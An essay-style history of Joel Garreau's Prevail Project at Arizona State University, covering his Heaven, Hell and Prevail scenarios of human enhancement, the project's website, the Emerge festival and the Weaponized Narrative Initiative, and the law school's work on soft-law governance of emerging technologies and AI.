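# Joel Garreau's Prevail Project at Arizona State University

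## The idea behind the project: the Prevail scenario, 2005–2009

In 2010, the journalist Joel Garreau started the Prevail Project: Wise Governance for Challenging Futures, a programme at Arizona State University's law school about whether people can direct the course of powerful technologies. Its name and central claim came from his 2005 book *Radical Evolution*.

Garreau came to the subject as a longtime reporter and editor at The Washington Post. Arizona State University's profile *Joel Garreau* lists two earlier books: *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981), which divided the continent by culture and economy, and *Edge City* (1991), about the new urban centres growing outside America's old downtowns. He had also worked as a scenario planner with the firm Global Business Network. Scenario planners write several credible stories about the future, instead of forecasting it, so that people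 can discover assumptions they hadn't noticed they were making.

### GRIN technologies and The Curve

*Radical Evolution* is about human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond their ordinary range. In the book's prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, Garreau argues that tools from fire to the aeroplane changed people's surroundings, and that four kinds of technology have now begun to change people themselves. He calls them the GRIN technologies, for genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules). His examples include a monkey at Duke University that moves objects by thought and a prototype exoskeleton that lets a soldier carry 180 pounds as if it were 4.4. He then imagines a law student about fifteen years in the future. Her classmates, who call themselves the Enhanced, have total recall and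 hardly sleep. She is a Natural, someone who could have the upgrades but declines them, and people without the money or education to consider them are The Rest.

The Curve, Garreau's name for exponential technological change, drives all this. He models it on Moore's Law. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the complexity of the cheapest chips doubled about every year, and the rule later became that computing power doubles every 18 months. Garreau counts nearly thirty doublings so far, about a billionfold increase. He reports that some people conclude that the last 20 years are a guide only to the next eight, and the last 50 only to the next 14. These figures are loose, because if the pace of change grows exponentially, the first pair implies that it doubles about every ten years and the second about every fifteen.

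The biologist James Bradley made a more serious complaint in *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century* (2007), pointing out that objective data for The Curve existed only for information technology, though Garreau seemed to believe in it for all four technologies. Bradley also thought Garreau would have left readers with a less radical picture if he had interviewed more laboratory scientists, who know how long even a modest discovery takes.

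### Three scenarios

Garreau tells three stories about where The Curve leads, each with a spokesman. In the Heaven scenario, people use technology to conquer disease, ignorance and death, and within two generations something far grander replaces humanity. Its spokesman is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the Hell scenario, the same technologies reach madmen or fools and destroy the species in about 25 years. Its spokesman is Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In the Prevail scenario, people shape the effects of technology instead of being carried along by it. Its spokesman is Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist and musician who gave virtual reality its name. The word "prevail" comes from William Faulkner's 1950 Nobel Prize speech, in which he declined to accept the end of man.

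In *Prevail*, the chapter that sets out the scenario, Garreau rejects the premise that Heaven and Hell share, that technology determines history. Those two scenarios differ only in whether the smooth curve points up or down. A graph of Prevail would have fits, starts, reverses and loops, because a smooth curve in technology need not produce a smooth curve in human affairs. Garreau draws a comparison with the Malthusians, who projected that industrial development would end in starvation, when the problem turned out to be obesity. Some reviewers placed Prevail midway between the other two scenarios. Bradley put it "somewhere between Heaven and Hell", and Thompson (2007), in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, called it middle-of-the-road. Garreau rejects that reading, since a midpoint would still have technology determining history, with a more moderate result.

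The scenarios differ over cause and effect, not over how happily they end. Garreau expects radical change in all three. Prevail could therefore go badly too, since people who are free to choose can choose wrongly, but he leaves little room for that. Thompson, a professor of religion, wanted the book to include chapters on "Flounder" and "Limit" as well, arguing that human decisions tend to be self-centred.

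Garreau says every version of Prevail starts from two principles. The first is that people have a long record of muddling through to improbable futures against forces that looked unstoppable. The second is that they manage it because ordinary people facing terrible odds rise to the occasion when it is the right thing to do, as Britain's "nation of shopkeepers" did against Nazi Germany. Many of his other examples are fictional, such as Huckleberry Finn tearing up the letter that would send Jim back to slavery, and Humphrey Bogart's Rick in *Casablanca*. These are better evidence of what audiences admire than of how societies behave.

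Garreau makes a stronger case in *You're not good enough!*, a newspaper article of July 2005. He recalls the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September 2001, whose passengers took under an hour to work out by phone what was happening and keep the plane from its target. They died doing so. But this example involves a few dozen people on a single morning. It is harder to show that whole societies do the same over decades, and a history that focuses on the times people came through will always make muddling through look reliable.

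### Lanier's measure of success

Lanier adds two propositions of his own to the two principles. The first is that people can creatively shape what technology does to human nature and society, even if it advances exponentially. The second is that Prevail's success is measured by whether the links between people, not transistors, grow more intense. If humans ever move beyond their present nature, Lanier expects many of them to do it together, and he has no interest in a lone superman.

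Lanier measures progress by how fully people can connect with each other, and he rejects two other measures. He rejects technical and economic progress because cheaper chips do not make anyone wiser and software gets worse as it gets bigger, so he expects any nanobots that threatened to eat humanity to crash first. Kurzweil replied that his company's speech-recognition software cost $5,000 for 1,000 words in 1985 and $50 for 100,000 words by the turn of the century. Lanier thinks moral progress is real, but that people who make it their goal tend to impose their own idea of the good on everyone else, which can end in holy wars. He sees connection growing through speech, writing, drama, printing, the telephone and the Internet, each of which gave people a fuller way of reaching other minds. His example of where this might lead is the giant cuttlefish, which communicates by playing moving patterns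 across its skin. He calls the whole progression a ramp and stresses that it is gradual and does not accelerate.

Lanier says that creativity and human nature cannot be measured, yet he recommends his ramp because it rests on "a real measurable achievement", whether people have understood each other. He gives no unit for measuring this. The closest he comes to a test is what he calls interesting group behaviour. He is not impressed that millions of people play online games, but he would be if a new kind of society emerged among them.

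### Swarming and the fall of Joseph Estrada

Garreau's main example of such behaviour is "swarming", in which people with mobile phones find they can gather at once without a leader. Many of his examples are light, such as the chain of text messages at the University of St Andrews that could tell a hundred young women within seconds where Prince William was drinking. The politically important one is the fall of President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines in January 2001. According to Garreau, crowds alerted by phone drove Estrada from power, and a Manila political scientist compared the speed to pizza delivery, with a rally arriving in 30 minutes. Phones also brought in people who would not otherwise have protested, such as office workers who got a message, took the lift down to the street, shouted for a while and went back to their desks.

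*New Media Played a Role in the People's Uprising*, written for Nieman Reports by Sheila Coronel, who ran the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, gives a fuller account. On the evening of 16 January, senators judging Estrada's impeachment trial voted not to admit new evidence against the president. Within an hour of the court adjourning, hundreds of people were out banging pans, and by midnight thousands stood on the highway called Edsa. People spread the call by text message, and over the four days of the uprising they used texts to tell each other when to march and where to bring food. About 4.5 million Filipinos had a text service, and they sent as many as 70 million messages that week.

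That supports Garreau on speed, but Coronel describes other causes besides text messaging. Television and radio had carried the trial live for three weeks, and many of the protesters had been watching. A palace insider had told the press about payoffs from illegal gambling. Activists, civic groups and Church organisations had already campaigned against Estrada by e-mail and on websites, so the phones made an existing opposition faster and larger. Coronel calls it a multimedia revolt, though Coronel had some stake in the press's share of the credit, having led a centre whose exposés fed into the impeachment charges. Another crowd on the same highway had helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, before text messaging existed.

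The Edsa protest is still a fair example of Lanier's group behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that people can steer technology. The protesters used existing mobile phones against a politician; they weren't deciding what phones should become. Better links also don't guarantee a good result. Garreau names the fax machines of Tiananmen Square among the forerunners, and the army crushed that protest. He grants that terrorists swarm too, and he worries that constant contact lets people live superficially and avoid knowing anyone well. If he is right, the connections on Lanier's ramp could become more numerous but worse.

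### Two lists of warning signs

A scenario is more useful if people can tell when it has begun, and Garreau closes the chapter with early warning signs of Prevail:

- Resistance to The Curve has a real effect worldwide.
- The world comes to see certain enhancement technologies as worth slowing or stopping, much as it avoided the use of nuclear weapons in the second half of the twentieth century.
- Researchers give up topics they consider too dangerous, or turn down money for them, or refuse sponsors such as corporations and the military.
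- Technologies that looked inevitable take much longer than anyone expected.
- Moore's Law stops being a reliable guide because chips reach physical limits, or computing power stops growing exponentially because software cannot keep up.
- Exponential change in technology shows little correlation with the development of society.

The list mixes human choices, such as researchers refusing dangerous work, with events nobody chooses, such as chips reaching a physical limit. A limit on chips would remove what drives both the Heaven and Hell scenarios, but it would not show that humans can direct technology, and someone who thought Prevail was nonsense could have predicted it. The final sign comes closest to Lanier's claim about technology and society, though it needs a measure of social development that Lanier says does not exist.

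About four years after the book, Garreau returned to the question in an essay for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He had promised in the book's prologue to report the scenarios without advocating any, but now he wrote that he rooted for Prevail. He also looked for different signs of it, most of which he put as questions. Mobile phones had gone from rare to common in 30 years, until there was more than one for every two people on earth, and economic and social change had followed in places such as Bangladesh and Nigeria. On eBay, millions of people produced complex results without leaders. Facebook was changing what "friend" meant, and YouTube had helped shape an election. He also asked about Twitter.

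The two lists test different claims. The book's signs mostly concern whether technology slows down or society breaks loose from it, while the essay's concern whether people are connecting in new ways. The lists can conflict, because everything in the essay depends on cheap computing, and therefore on Moore's Law continuing. If chips kept improving and billions of people joined social networks, but no country slowed a single dangerous technology, the world would show the signs in the essay but few of those in the book. To connect the lists, Garreau needs a further claim, which neither list tests, that better-connected people become better at governing their tools.

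Garreau's book sets a standard for Prevail, which is that people succeed in practical ways at slowing change they think is bad or speeding up change they think is good. He excludes rhetoric alone, protests that change little, and restrictions that only move the work from North America to Asia. The popularity of eBay falls far short of this standard.

### Objections and replies

The political scientist Charles Rubin thought Garreau had the wrong idea of Hell. In *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, a review for The New Atlantis, Rubin (2006) observes that Hell arrives when the GRIN technologies fail or get out of control, while Heaven, and the Prevail that comes to resemble it, arrive when they succeed. He argues that success could be hellish too, since everybody getting what he wants does not mean that things work out for the best. Garreau's book contains part of an answer. Lanier most fears that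 people will shrink themselves to suit their machines, by arranging their finances to suit a credit-rating program or learning what an automated school test requires. And the law student in the prologue is lonely in a world where the enhancements work perfectly. But enhancement itself hardly troubles Lanier, provided the enhanced stay connected with everyone else, and he does not answer Rubin's harder question of which powers a wise society would decline to develop.

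In Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Garreau had interviewed for the book, complained that the scenarios were not carefully delineated and that it was unclear whether they were all separate possibilities. The Hell scenario, for instance, covers both Joy's fear of extinction and the bioethicist Leon Kass's worry that technological mastery could undermine human dignity. Garreau can reply that scenarios are supposed to overlap, since he warns in the prologue that the future is usually a combination of all of them. That is a reasonable defence of the stories but a poor one of the warning signs, which are useful only if an observer can tell one scenario from another.

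Jamais Cascio, who had known Garreau for about a decade and advised him early in the writing, raised more practical objections. In *Remaking Ourselves*, published in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, Cascio (2006) found that Garreau underplayed international competition as a driver of technology, relied too heavily on older establishment thinkers, and put less emphasis on speeding up good technologies than on holding back dangerous ones. The definition of Prevail covers both speeding up and holding back, but the warning signs are nearly all about holding back. Garreau had seen the problem of competition, since he refuses to count a restriction that merely moves the work abroad, but he does not explain how rival countries would come to agree on one that works. The objection about competition seems the most damaging of the three to a scenario about control.

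Garreau himself concedes that Prevail does not specify a path to its outcome. He writes that the mean-spirited may say it expects "a very large miracle", while the more sympathetic may say it expects "many millions of small miracles". He describes the scenario as a hunch and as faith in human cussedness. In his 2006 Edge essay, *Suppose Faulkner was right?*, he presents it as something he hopes for.

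Later he tried to supply a mechanism. Garreau (2015), in *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, worries that institutions working at their usual pace fall further behind technology, then supposes that bottom-up human responses might be rising rapidly on a second curve. This departs from Lanier, who could accept a gradual ramp because he denied that the social effects of technology follow The Curve at all. Garreau needed a faster response, since a steady one would fall behind technology that keeps doubling. As evidence for the second curve, he cited the printing press and what came after it, along with eBay, Wikipedia and Twitter, but he gave no measurements. If such a curve exists, someone might push it upwards. Arizona State University says this idea was behind all the projects Garreau launched there, which aimed to speed up human cooperation as the Pentagon's research agency,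 DARPA, speeds up technology.

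## The Prevail Project at the law school, from 2010

Garreau started at Arizona State in January 2010. He became Lincoln Professor of Law, Culture and Values and director of the Prevail Project, according to ASU News' *Influential author joins ASU to direct new law project*. He also joined the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a university group that studies how society governs technical change.

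### What the project was for

Garreau described the project as a joint effort to collect early warning signs that the Prevail scenario might be coming. That would have turned the list at the end of his chapter into a research programme. Paul Schiff Berman, the law school's dean, called the project a think tank and saw its director's job differently. He wanted Garreau, a journalist, to link the work of the school's Center for Law, Science and Innovation to a national and international policy audience. Peter French, who directed the university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics, hoped Garreau would explain its research on human enhancement and the military to the general public, a task French thought others might find difficult.

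David Guston, who directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society, had in mind a method his group practised and called anticipatory governance. It meant looking ahead at what a technology might do, drawing the public into the discussion, and having social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. Garreau had collaborated with the group for a couple of years. He said he liked Arizona State because it had broken down the barriers between the "makers" of the future and the "arm wavers, like me". The announcement gave no budget, staff or list of planned publications.

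Some of Garreau's new colleagues had already questioned him in public. Berman announced the appointment while introducing him at a CSPO workshop in autumn 2009. Lippard, a blogger taking a law-school class on technology, wrote up the talk and the discussion. Garreau told the audience that top-down organisations could not cope with rapid change and that the interesting responses would come from leaderless groups. Gary Marchant, whose centre the project was about to join, replied that bottom-up action worried him because it had also produced witch trials. Garreau admitted that his scenario showed "a shocking faith in human nature", but this did not resolve Marchant's worry.

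Guston asked who would get the benefits, and said things were getting worse for men in post-Soviet Russia and adults in Africa. Garreau agreed that a split between enhanced people and everyone else was a nightmare. He thought abundance might prevent it, because mass production could make laboratory-grown organs cheap. He added that people in the developing world had adapted mobile phones to new uses faster than people in the developed world had.

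Garreau was most specific about governance, the word in the project's subtitle. He said Washington could not respond fast enough, so other countries might find dramatically different ways to govern. He imagined Indians being willing to release a malaria drug when it was merely good enough, as Microsoft releases software, and to accept 10,000 or 100,000 casualties to cure a billion people. He called this an interesting development, and summed up his view as "try everything, see what sticks, and fast." But somebody has to decide on a country's behalf to accept those deaths, and Garreau did not explain who would decide or what the people taking the drug could do about it.

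In the blog post, Lippard added his own complaint about Garreau's examples of leaderless behaviour, which were eBay, YouTube and Twitter. He pointed out that top-down corporations run all three and that other top-down institutions can co-opt them, a problem Garreau himself encountered in 2017.

### Military technology and other talks

The project's early public record is mostly about soldiers. The Lincoln Center managed CETMONS, a consortium on emerging military technology that studied subjects such as robotic and enhanced soldiers. Garreau looked forward to working with the consortium. He asked people to imagine that somebody had raised such ethical questions in 1944, before the first atomic bomb.

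On 22–23 April 2010, the consortium's member universities presented a year of research at the McCain Conference at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis. ASU News' *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010) announced that Garreau would sit on a panel about enhancing soldiers with drugs, machines and genetic technologies. The panel was to review the ethical arguments on both sides and recommend education, policy and legal initiatives. On 29 April, he joined a political scientist and a life scientist at an open forum on campus. According to ASU News' *Garreau on military technology forum*, CETMONS sponsored the forum with The Triple Helix, a student-run discussion group.

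Garreau was a guest at both, and also at Ford's conference on future trends in Dearborn, Michigan. ASU News' *Law professor gives keynote, video interview at Ford conference* reported that he gave the closing keynote there. Each time, the university's announcement called him director of the Prevail Project, which can make the project look busier than it was.

In 2010, the university described Garreau as a "thrust group leader" for the Seven Horizons Project within CETMONS, which suggests that he ran one of the consortium's working groups. His later Arizona State University profile lists him as its founding director. Neither description mentions any findings or reports. In September 2014, CETMONS held a conference on robotic weapons, cyber warfare, military genomics and non-lethal weapons. It set aside the Saturday for its thrust groups, but neither Seven Horizons nor Garreau appeared in the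 programme.

No course, syllabus or formal publication seems to carry the Prevail Project's name. CSPO's list of Garreau's talks and writing includes a public discussion in March 2010 about hype in news coverage of nanotechnology and an essay from that summer called "Environmentalism as Religion", but the list credits neither to the project. As far as the public record shows, Garreau never published a count of the warning signs he had set out to collect.

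### prevailproject.org

The project itself produced a website. The launch announcement, ASU News' *Prevail Project launches global gathering place*, is undated, but the site was live by 4 December 2011, when the science-fiction writer David Brin recommended it to his readers. By then Garreau wanted to do more than collect signs, and he described the project as a worldwide attempt to speed up the social response to technology "to match or exceed the pace of technological change". Michael Crow, the university's president, called it "perhaps our most intellectually open exercise".

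Garreau wanted the site to be for "everybody from my mother to technologists inventing the future". Readers could become authors and help direct discussion groups on subjects including human enhancement, learning, stronger and faster communities, and how to think critically about the future. The site was to carry videos, essays, blogs and tweets. Its resources page recommended *Alone Together*, in which Sherry Turkle argues that people have come to expect more from technology and less from each other. The page also linked to "change agents" such as MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, which studies how groups of people and computers can act more intelligently.

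This was a sensible way to test Garreau's theory that large numbers of people can work out surprising responses without a leader. If he was right, a site that let its readers run the discussions should have produced some. The university published the plan for these groups but apparently not their results, such as how many people joined or whether any group's ideas led to action elsewhere.

Five writers opened the site with essays on what "prevailing" meant to them, and they meant quite different things:

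- **Bruce Sterling**, the science-fiction writer, called prevailing a "moral act". People who break open Pandora's box have to own what comes out, and they do not escape "law, culture and values" (a nod to Garreau's job title) but face the awful task of creating their own.
- **Jamais Cascio**, who had advised Garreau on the book, wrote that technologies are expressions of people, and neither alter nor degrade human nature. They will "make us who we are", as they always have.
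- **Bill McKibben**, the environmental campaigner, was trying to prevail through non-violent resistance to a tar-sands oil pipeline. He thought the odds were against him because "money remains awfully powerful".
- **Witold Rybczynski**, the architecture critic, argued that a golden age before technology is a dangerous myth, and that technologies enable a world that already exists.
- **Jay Ogilvy**, a co-founder of Global Business Network, where Garreau had been a scenario planner, wanted to make room for empathy in a digital world. He quoted the idea of a "gradual ramp" of connection between people, which is Lanier's.

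Cascio and McKibben are the furthest apart. McKibben had written *Enough*, a book about the dangers of genetic engineering to human existence, and was now trying to stop a pipeline. Cascio argues that both critics and enthusiasts of technology miss that it has always shaped people. If that is right, it is hard to see what failing to prevail would look like, since whatever people became would still be an expression of themselves. Rybczynski's warning about golden ages fits with Cascio's essay, but it doesn't apply to McKibben's campaign, because a person can oppose a pipeline without believing that life was better before pipelines.

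Sterling put the burden on whoever opens the box and seems to have expected them to need new values, while Ogilvy wanted to protect something old, the bond between people. Ogilvy's gradual ramp also fits badly with Garreau's aim of matching the pace of technology. Garreau did not address this mismatch until he proposed his second curve in 2015.

Of the five, only McKibben described an ongoing attempt to control a technology. His campaign against an oil pipeline comes closest to the standard in Garreau's book, that people actually slow down a change they think is bad. But a pipeline is not a GRIN technology, and McKibben expected to lose.

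Nearly two years after Garreau's appointment, Brin (2011), in *Taking on Ambitious Projects*, found the project "still kind of amorphous". He saw it as one of many efforts to get people solving problems instead of arguing over whether to use the market or the state. He thought the site was worth a visit, if only for the lines from Faulkner's Nobel speech. Brin was friendly to the project, and his description seems fair because the opening essayists did not agree on what its name meant.

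### Future Tense and Emerge

Garreau also helped to start two ventures that reached a wider public. One, Future Tense, is a partnership between Arizona State, the online magazine Slate and New America, a Washington think tank. The three sponsored an early conference, "Warring Futures", on how biotechnology and robotics were changing the military and would go on to change everyone else, according to ASU News' *Defense technologies raise critical questions*. Slate published Future Tense articles, and the university's Center for Science and the Imagination now hosts others, such as Maynard's on why the film *Soylent Green* got 2022 so wrong. Future Tense is connected to the Prevail Project through Garreau himself, whose March 2017 biography on Stratfor's website lists the two as separate interests.

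Emerge, a festival of art and technology, has a firmer connection to the project. Arizona State University's *‘Emerge’ event attracts industry leaders, changemakers in redesigning futures* (2012) lists the Prevail Project, six other parts of the university, and Intel among the sponsors of the first festival, held on 1–3 March 2012. Garreau was one of three principal organisers, with Cynthia Selin, who studied the social side of nanotechnology, and Thanassis Rikakis, who ran the school of arts, media and engineering. The festival is the only event the project is recorded as having sponsored.

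The organisers planned to begin with presentations from eight areas of the university's research, then send artists, engineers and students into workshops together. Several workshop leaders, including Sterling, practised "design fiction", in which people make stories, games or objects from an imagined future so that others can try out that future and react to it. On the Saturday, the public could see the results and hear from speakers including Sterling and Turkle. Garreau was delighted that a Nobel laureate had agreed to attend a workshop without leading it.

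In an interview that week on Arizona PBS, he said the point of mixing artists with technologists was that "ordinary people can understand and take control of their own futures". The interviewer, Ted Simons, asked whether the effort also needed democratic governance and some accountability. Selin answered that sustainability, equity and democracy would be themes throughout the conversations. Those are the right values, but Selin didn't explain how a visitor's opinion would get from the festival to a laboratory or a legislature.

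Garreau also said in the interview that people at the university were creating organisms that eat carbon dioxide and excrete gasoline, which he hoped would be ready within five years. In his 2009 talk he had described the geneticist Craig Venter's plan to have such an organism by the end of that year. The book lists a technology taking much longer than expected as a sign of Prevail.

The festival became an annual event, and the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Emerge 2019 celebrates invention* describes some of what it produced. In 2013 Sterling and his collaborators used laser cutters to carve modern petroglyphs into Arizona rock. The jazz musician David Rothenberg performed with flying drones in 2014. In 2015 the artist Jonathon Keats installed a pinhole camera meant to take a single photograph of Tempe over a thousand years. The theme that year was choices and values, and in Arizona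 State University's *Redesigning the future through technology + art* (2015) Garreau said the festival "asks what kinds of futures we should build together". Emerge still listed him as co-director in 2016, when visitors tried out sports for the year 2040. The festival's description of itself mentions a 2022 edition.

Garreau and Ed Finn, the center's director, also edited an ethics report for the 2014 festival, with the cover title *The Future of Me*. It is the closest thing to a formal publication by people connected with the project, but it came out under Emerge's name. An Emerge staff list from about the same time gives Garreau's titles as founding director of the Emerge Center and director of the Prevail Project.

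Emerge gave many people a chance to handle an imagined future and argue about it, which is an achievement for a university festival. Slowing or redirecting a technology would be a much larger one, and the festival's own accounts include no example of this.

### The Weaponized Narrative Initiative

In 2017 Garreau set up the Weaponized Narrative Initiative at the university's Center on the Future of War with Brad Allenby, an engineer and ethicist who had chaired CETMONS. ASU News (2017) explained weaponized narrative as the use of technology and psychology to manipulate groups or whole nations by spreading distorted information. According to *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative*, the two men had introduced the term on 3 January 2017 in an article for Defense One, a national security news site. The Center on the Future of War's *Research* page says that a first report followed in March, in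 time for a conference in Washington, and that journalists and analysts around the world took up the term. Garreau also hosted the initiative's podcast, which the directory Chartable lists.

The initiative's subject was awkward for the Prevail scenario. Lanier had measured progress by the links between people, and Garreau had cited social media as evidence that those links were growing. Allenby described how an attacker could use the same media to isolate like-minded communities and feed them messages that reinforced their beliefs, weakening the connections between citizens who disagreed even as more people were in contact.

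Garreau's own account had changed too. In ASU News' *The dangers of weaponized narratives* (2017), he said that the volume, speed and variety of information had exploded and "We can't keep up." He complained that the ability to understand an attack, let alone defend against it, lay with "famously secretive" corporations. Facebook had taken almost a year to reveal research confirming that attackers had used its platform against the American election, and still had not explained exactly how. This is close to Lippard's point, made on his blog in 2009, that leaderless crowds gather on platforms somebody else controls.

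Garreau's remedy was for companies to see it as a patriotic duty to tell customers about an attack at once. When the interviewer asked whether government should regulate hateful content or stay out of it, he replied that the initiative aimed to figure out what was coming and do something about it rapidly, with a team that included Washington policy experts and military people. In 2009 he had said that anyone waiting for a congressional committee chairman to save them was pathetic. His new plan depended on help from the kind of institutions he had dismissed, though he still did not advocate regulation.

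The university's announcement of the initiative did not mention the Prevail Project. The link comes from Garreau's later profile, which describes everything he launched at Arizona State as building on the Prevail scenario. The initiative left few traces after its first years. One is a list of names in a report by the ASU Threatcasting Lab (2020), which works out possible future threats. The list gives the initiative as Garreau's affiliation.

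### The Guide Project and Garreau's present position

The Guide Project, based at the university's Design School, returned to the optimism of 2010. Garreau was a founding co-director. Its premise is that a growing number of organisations already design futures successfully, so someone should find out what works for them and pass it on. It planned a guidebook, *How to Design the Future*, built as a "pattern language", a set of short reusable rules that people can combine. The rules have their own web pages. One, *Pattern 417*, advises readers to watch for eruptions of new language and is marked "In Progress".

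The Guide Project's website does not name the Prevail Project but uses almost the same wording. Both projects set out to find novel ways to "imagine – and then create" a human future in which people can thrive. The Guide Project went usefully further than prevailproject.org by proposing to study groups with practical results instead of asking writers what they hoped for. Its site gives no date for a finished guidebook.

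Garreau is now an emeritus professor. His university profile credits him as "midwife" of Polyplexus, a partnership with DARPA, and the website of The Garreau Group, his network of sources, lists him as a Future Tense fellow at New America. The last dated sign that the Prevail Project was still active is the Stratfor biography of March 2017, which counted it among his "current passions" but did not mention any activities at the time.

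## Regulating technology that outpaces the law, 2010–2026

The Prevail Project claims that governance depends on society responding to a technology at least as fast as the technology changes, and that this response must come mainly from the bottom up. When he took the job, Garreau told ASU News that what matters is how many "ornery, imaginative, unpredictable human beings" can come together to find surprising ways of meeting their challenges. He thought people would control their destinies "only in this bottom-up way".

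The Center for Law, Science and Innovation, the project's partner at the law school, was already studying how the law handles new technology before Garreau arrived. Gary Marchant, a lawyer with a doctorate in genetics, has directed it since 2001. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a December 2008 workshop on pacing law and ethics with science, and a National Science Foundation grant on adapting law to rapid technological change that began three months before Garreau started. Douglas Sylvester, the interim dean, told ASU News that partnering with the project would push the school's thinking "towards the horizon". Nobody at the university seems to have credited the centre's research to the project, though Marchant has cited Garreau's *Radical Evolution* on the technological revolutions under way.

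### The pacing problem

Marchant calls the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he added that traditional regulation covers whether a product is safe and works, but not privacy, autonomy or human enhancement.

American law falls behind technology at every stage. A legislature can take up only a few subjects in a session, and often addresses a technology only after a disaster. Once it passes a statute, it may not revisit it for decades. An agency then has to turn the statute into detailed rules. It publishes a draft, collects comments and prepares analyses thorough enough to survive a court challenge, a process so slow that administrative lawyers speak of "ossification". Courts come last, and they rule on past conduct. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's monopoly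 in 2001, it was judging conduct from six years earlier, a gap it called "an eternity in the computer industry".

Statutes also preserve what people believed when they wrote them. In 1958, when scientists thought few substances caused cancer, Congress banned any food additive found to cause it in people or animals. Researchers later found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held them to the law's wording, and Congress did not update it until 1996.

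Marchant (2019) argues in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI is even harder to regulate. It is used across industries and spans the jurisdictions of several agencies, and no agency is responsible for some of its risks, such as unemployment and biased algorithms. Governments competing with each other also hesitate to hold back their own companies.

Some legal scholars doubt that speed is the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says the assumption that rapid technological change needs equally rapid lawmaking is intuitive and widely held, but "often wrong". This objection applies to Garreau as much as to Marchant, because keeping pace with technology matters only if falling behind does harm. Often it does no harm, because existing law already applies to the new technology, as when a law against fraud covers fraud committed with new software. The objection is weaker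 for the risks Marchant stresses, which no existing law covers.

### How a standard or code can move sooner

Marchant's answer is soft law, meaning standards, codes and commitments that set expectations but governments cannot directly enforce. Any organisation can write such measures without waiting for a statute or going through an agency's rulemaking. They can address any concern the technology raises and apply in several countries at once. Different groups can also try different versions and drop the ones that fail.

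Marchant's fastest example took a single meeting. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, brought AI researchers to the Asilomar conference centre in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. By September 2018 the state's legislature had passed a resolution supporting them. The principles are very general. One is that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why.

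Soft law is quick when people need to agree only on generalities, but it loses much of this advantage when they try to write precise rules. The engineering society IEEE began an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. More than 250 experts contributed to a guide, and committees began work on 14 standards that they planned to finish by the end of 2021, a five-year schedule not much faster than the Microsoft case. South Korea's government began a robot ethics charter in 2007 and had still not posted a final version when Marchant was writing in 2019.

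Garreau and Marchant agree that Congress and the agencies cannot keep up with technology and that someone else has to act first. Marchant's case for running several experiments at once is close to Garreau's advice to try everything and see what sticks. But Garreau looks to networks of ordinary people to run the experiments, while the centre looks to lawyers, firms, standards bodies and agencies. The panel for *Using Soft Law for Technology Governance*, an ASU Law conference session on the opportunities and risks of soft law, included Marchant, a think-tank analyst and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies.

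A standards committee's drafts and comment periods offer some protection against the witch trials that Marchant feared from bottom-up action, but committee members often have a stake in the result. Garreau's networks are open to anyone, but he never explained how they would agree on a rule or get a company to follow it.

Marchant and Wendell Wallach, a Yale scholar who works on the governance of technology, proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee that would keep track of all the soft law on a technology, point out contradictions and bring the parties together. It would also give early warning of problems that no programme covered. Garreau wanted early warnings too, but of people rising to the challenge. In 2019 Marchant still listed the committee's funding, staff and powers as open questions.

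### The annual conference

Marchant and Wallach also started the centre's conference on governing emerging technologies. In ASU News' *Emerging technology, ethics and the law*, Marchant recalls visiting Wallach and realising that people working on quite different technologies faced similar problems and had nowhere to compare notes. The first conference was on 20–21 May 2013, more than three years after Garreau joined the law school.

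The Kurzweil Library's *Second Annual Conference on Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2014) announced a three-day meeting at a resort in Scottsdale, on subjects from nanotechnology and geoengineering to human enhancement. The premise was that experience with one technology could help with the others, and the organisers have kept to it. The tenth conference, in 2023, had more than 100 speakers and just over 200 registrants, which suggests that it drew specialists rather than the general public Garreau wanted for his website.

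The most recent meeting was on 21–22 May 2026. ASU Law's *Governance of Emerging Technologies and Science* (2026) lists main sessions on trust in health care, space law, who governs AI, and AI companions and intimate robots. One speaker, Ali Ekber Cinar of McGill University, questioned the centre's own premise that law cannot keep up with technology.

There is no sign that Garreau took part in the centre's main public event. He is not listed in that programme or the previous year's, ASU Law's *Governance of Emerging Technologies and Science* (2025). The announcements for 2014 and 2023 don't mention him, though neither names every speaker. Brad Allenby, his partner in the Weaponized Narrative Initiative, spoke in both 2025 and 2026. Garreau did discuss the subject elsewhere, as one of two guests at a Council on Foreign Relations meeting on technology and policy.

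### Counting soft law for AI

In 2021 Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a research fellow at Arizona State, and Marchant published what was then the largest collection of soft-law programmes for AI. In the Carnegie Council interview *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gutierrez said they wanted to find every place where people were using soft law to govern AI, whatever the issue, institution or country. They used a scoping review, a systematic search that maps what exists without judging how well it works.

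Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* describes 634 soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, each labelled with up to 107 variables and themes. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. Governments and other public bodies had created 36% of them, which surprised Marchant, since people usually think of soft law as the work of companies and non-profits. That share also fits poorly with Garreau's view that the quick responses come from outside government.

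Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing their terms. The share with working mechanisms may be lower, because a programme can mention a committee that never meets. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclose that the Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours limited government, funded the Arizona State project behind a special journal issue on AI soft law. The funding is a reason to examine the case for voluntary rules closely, although the 30% figure does little to support that case.

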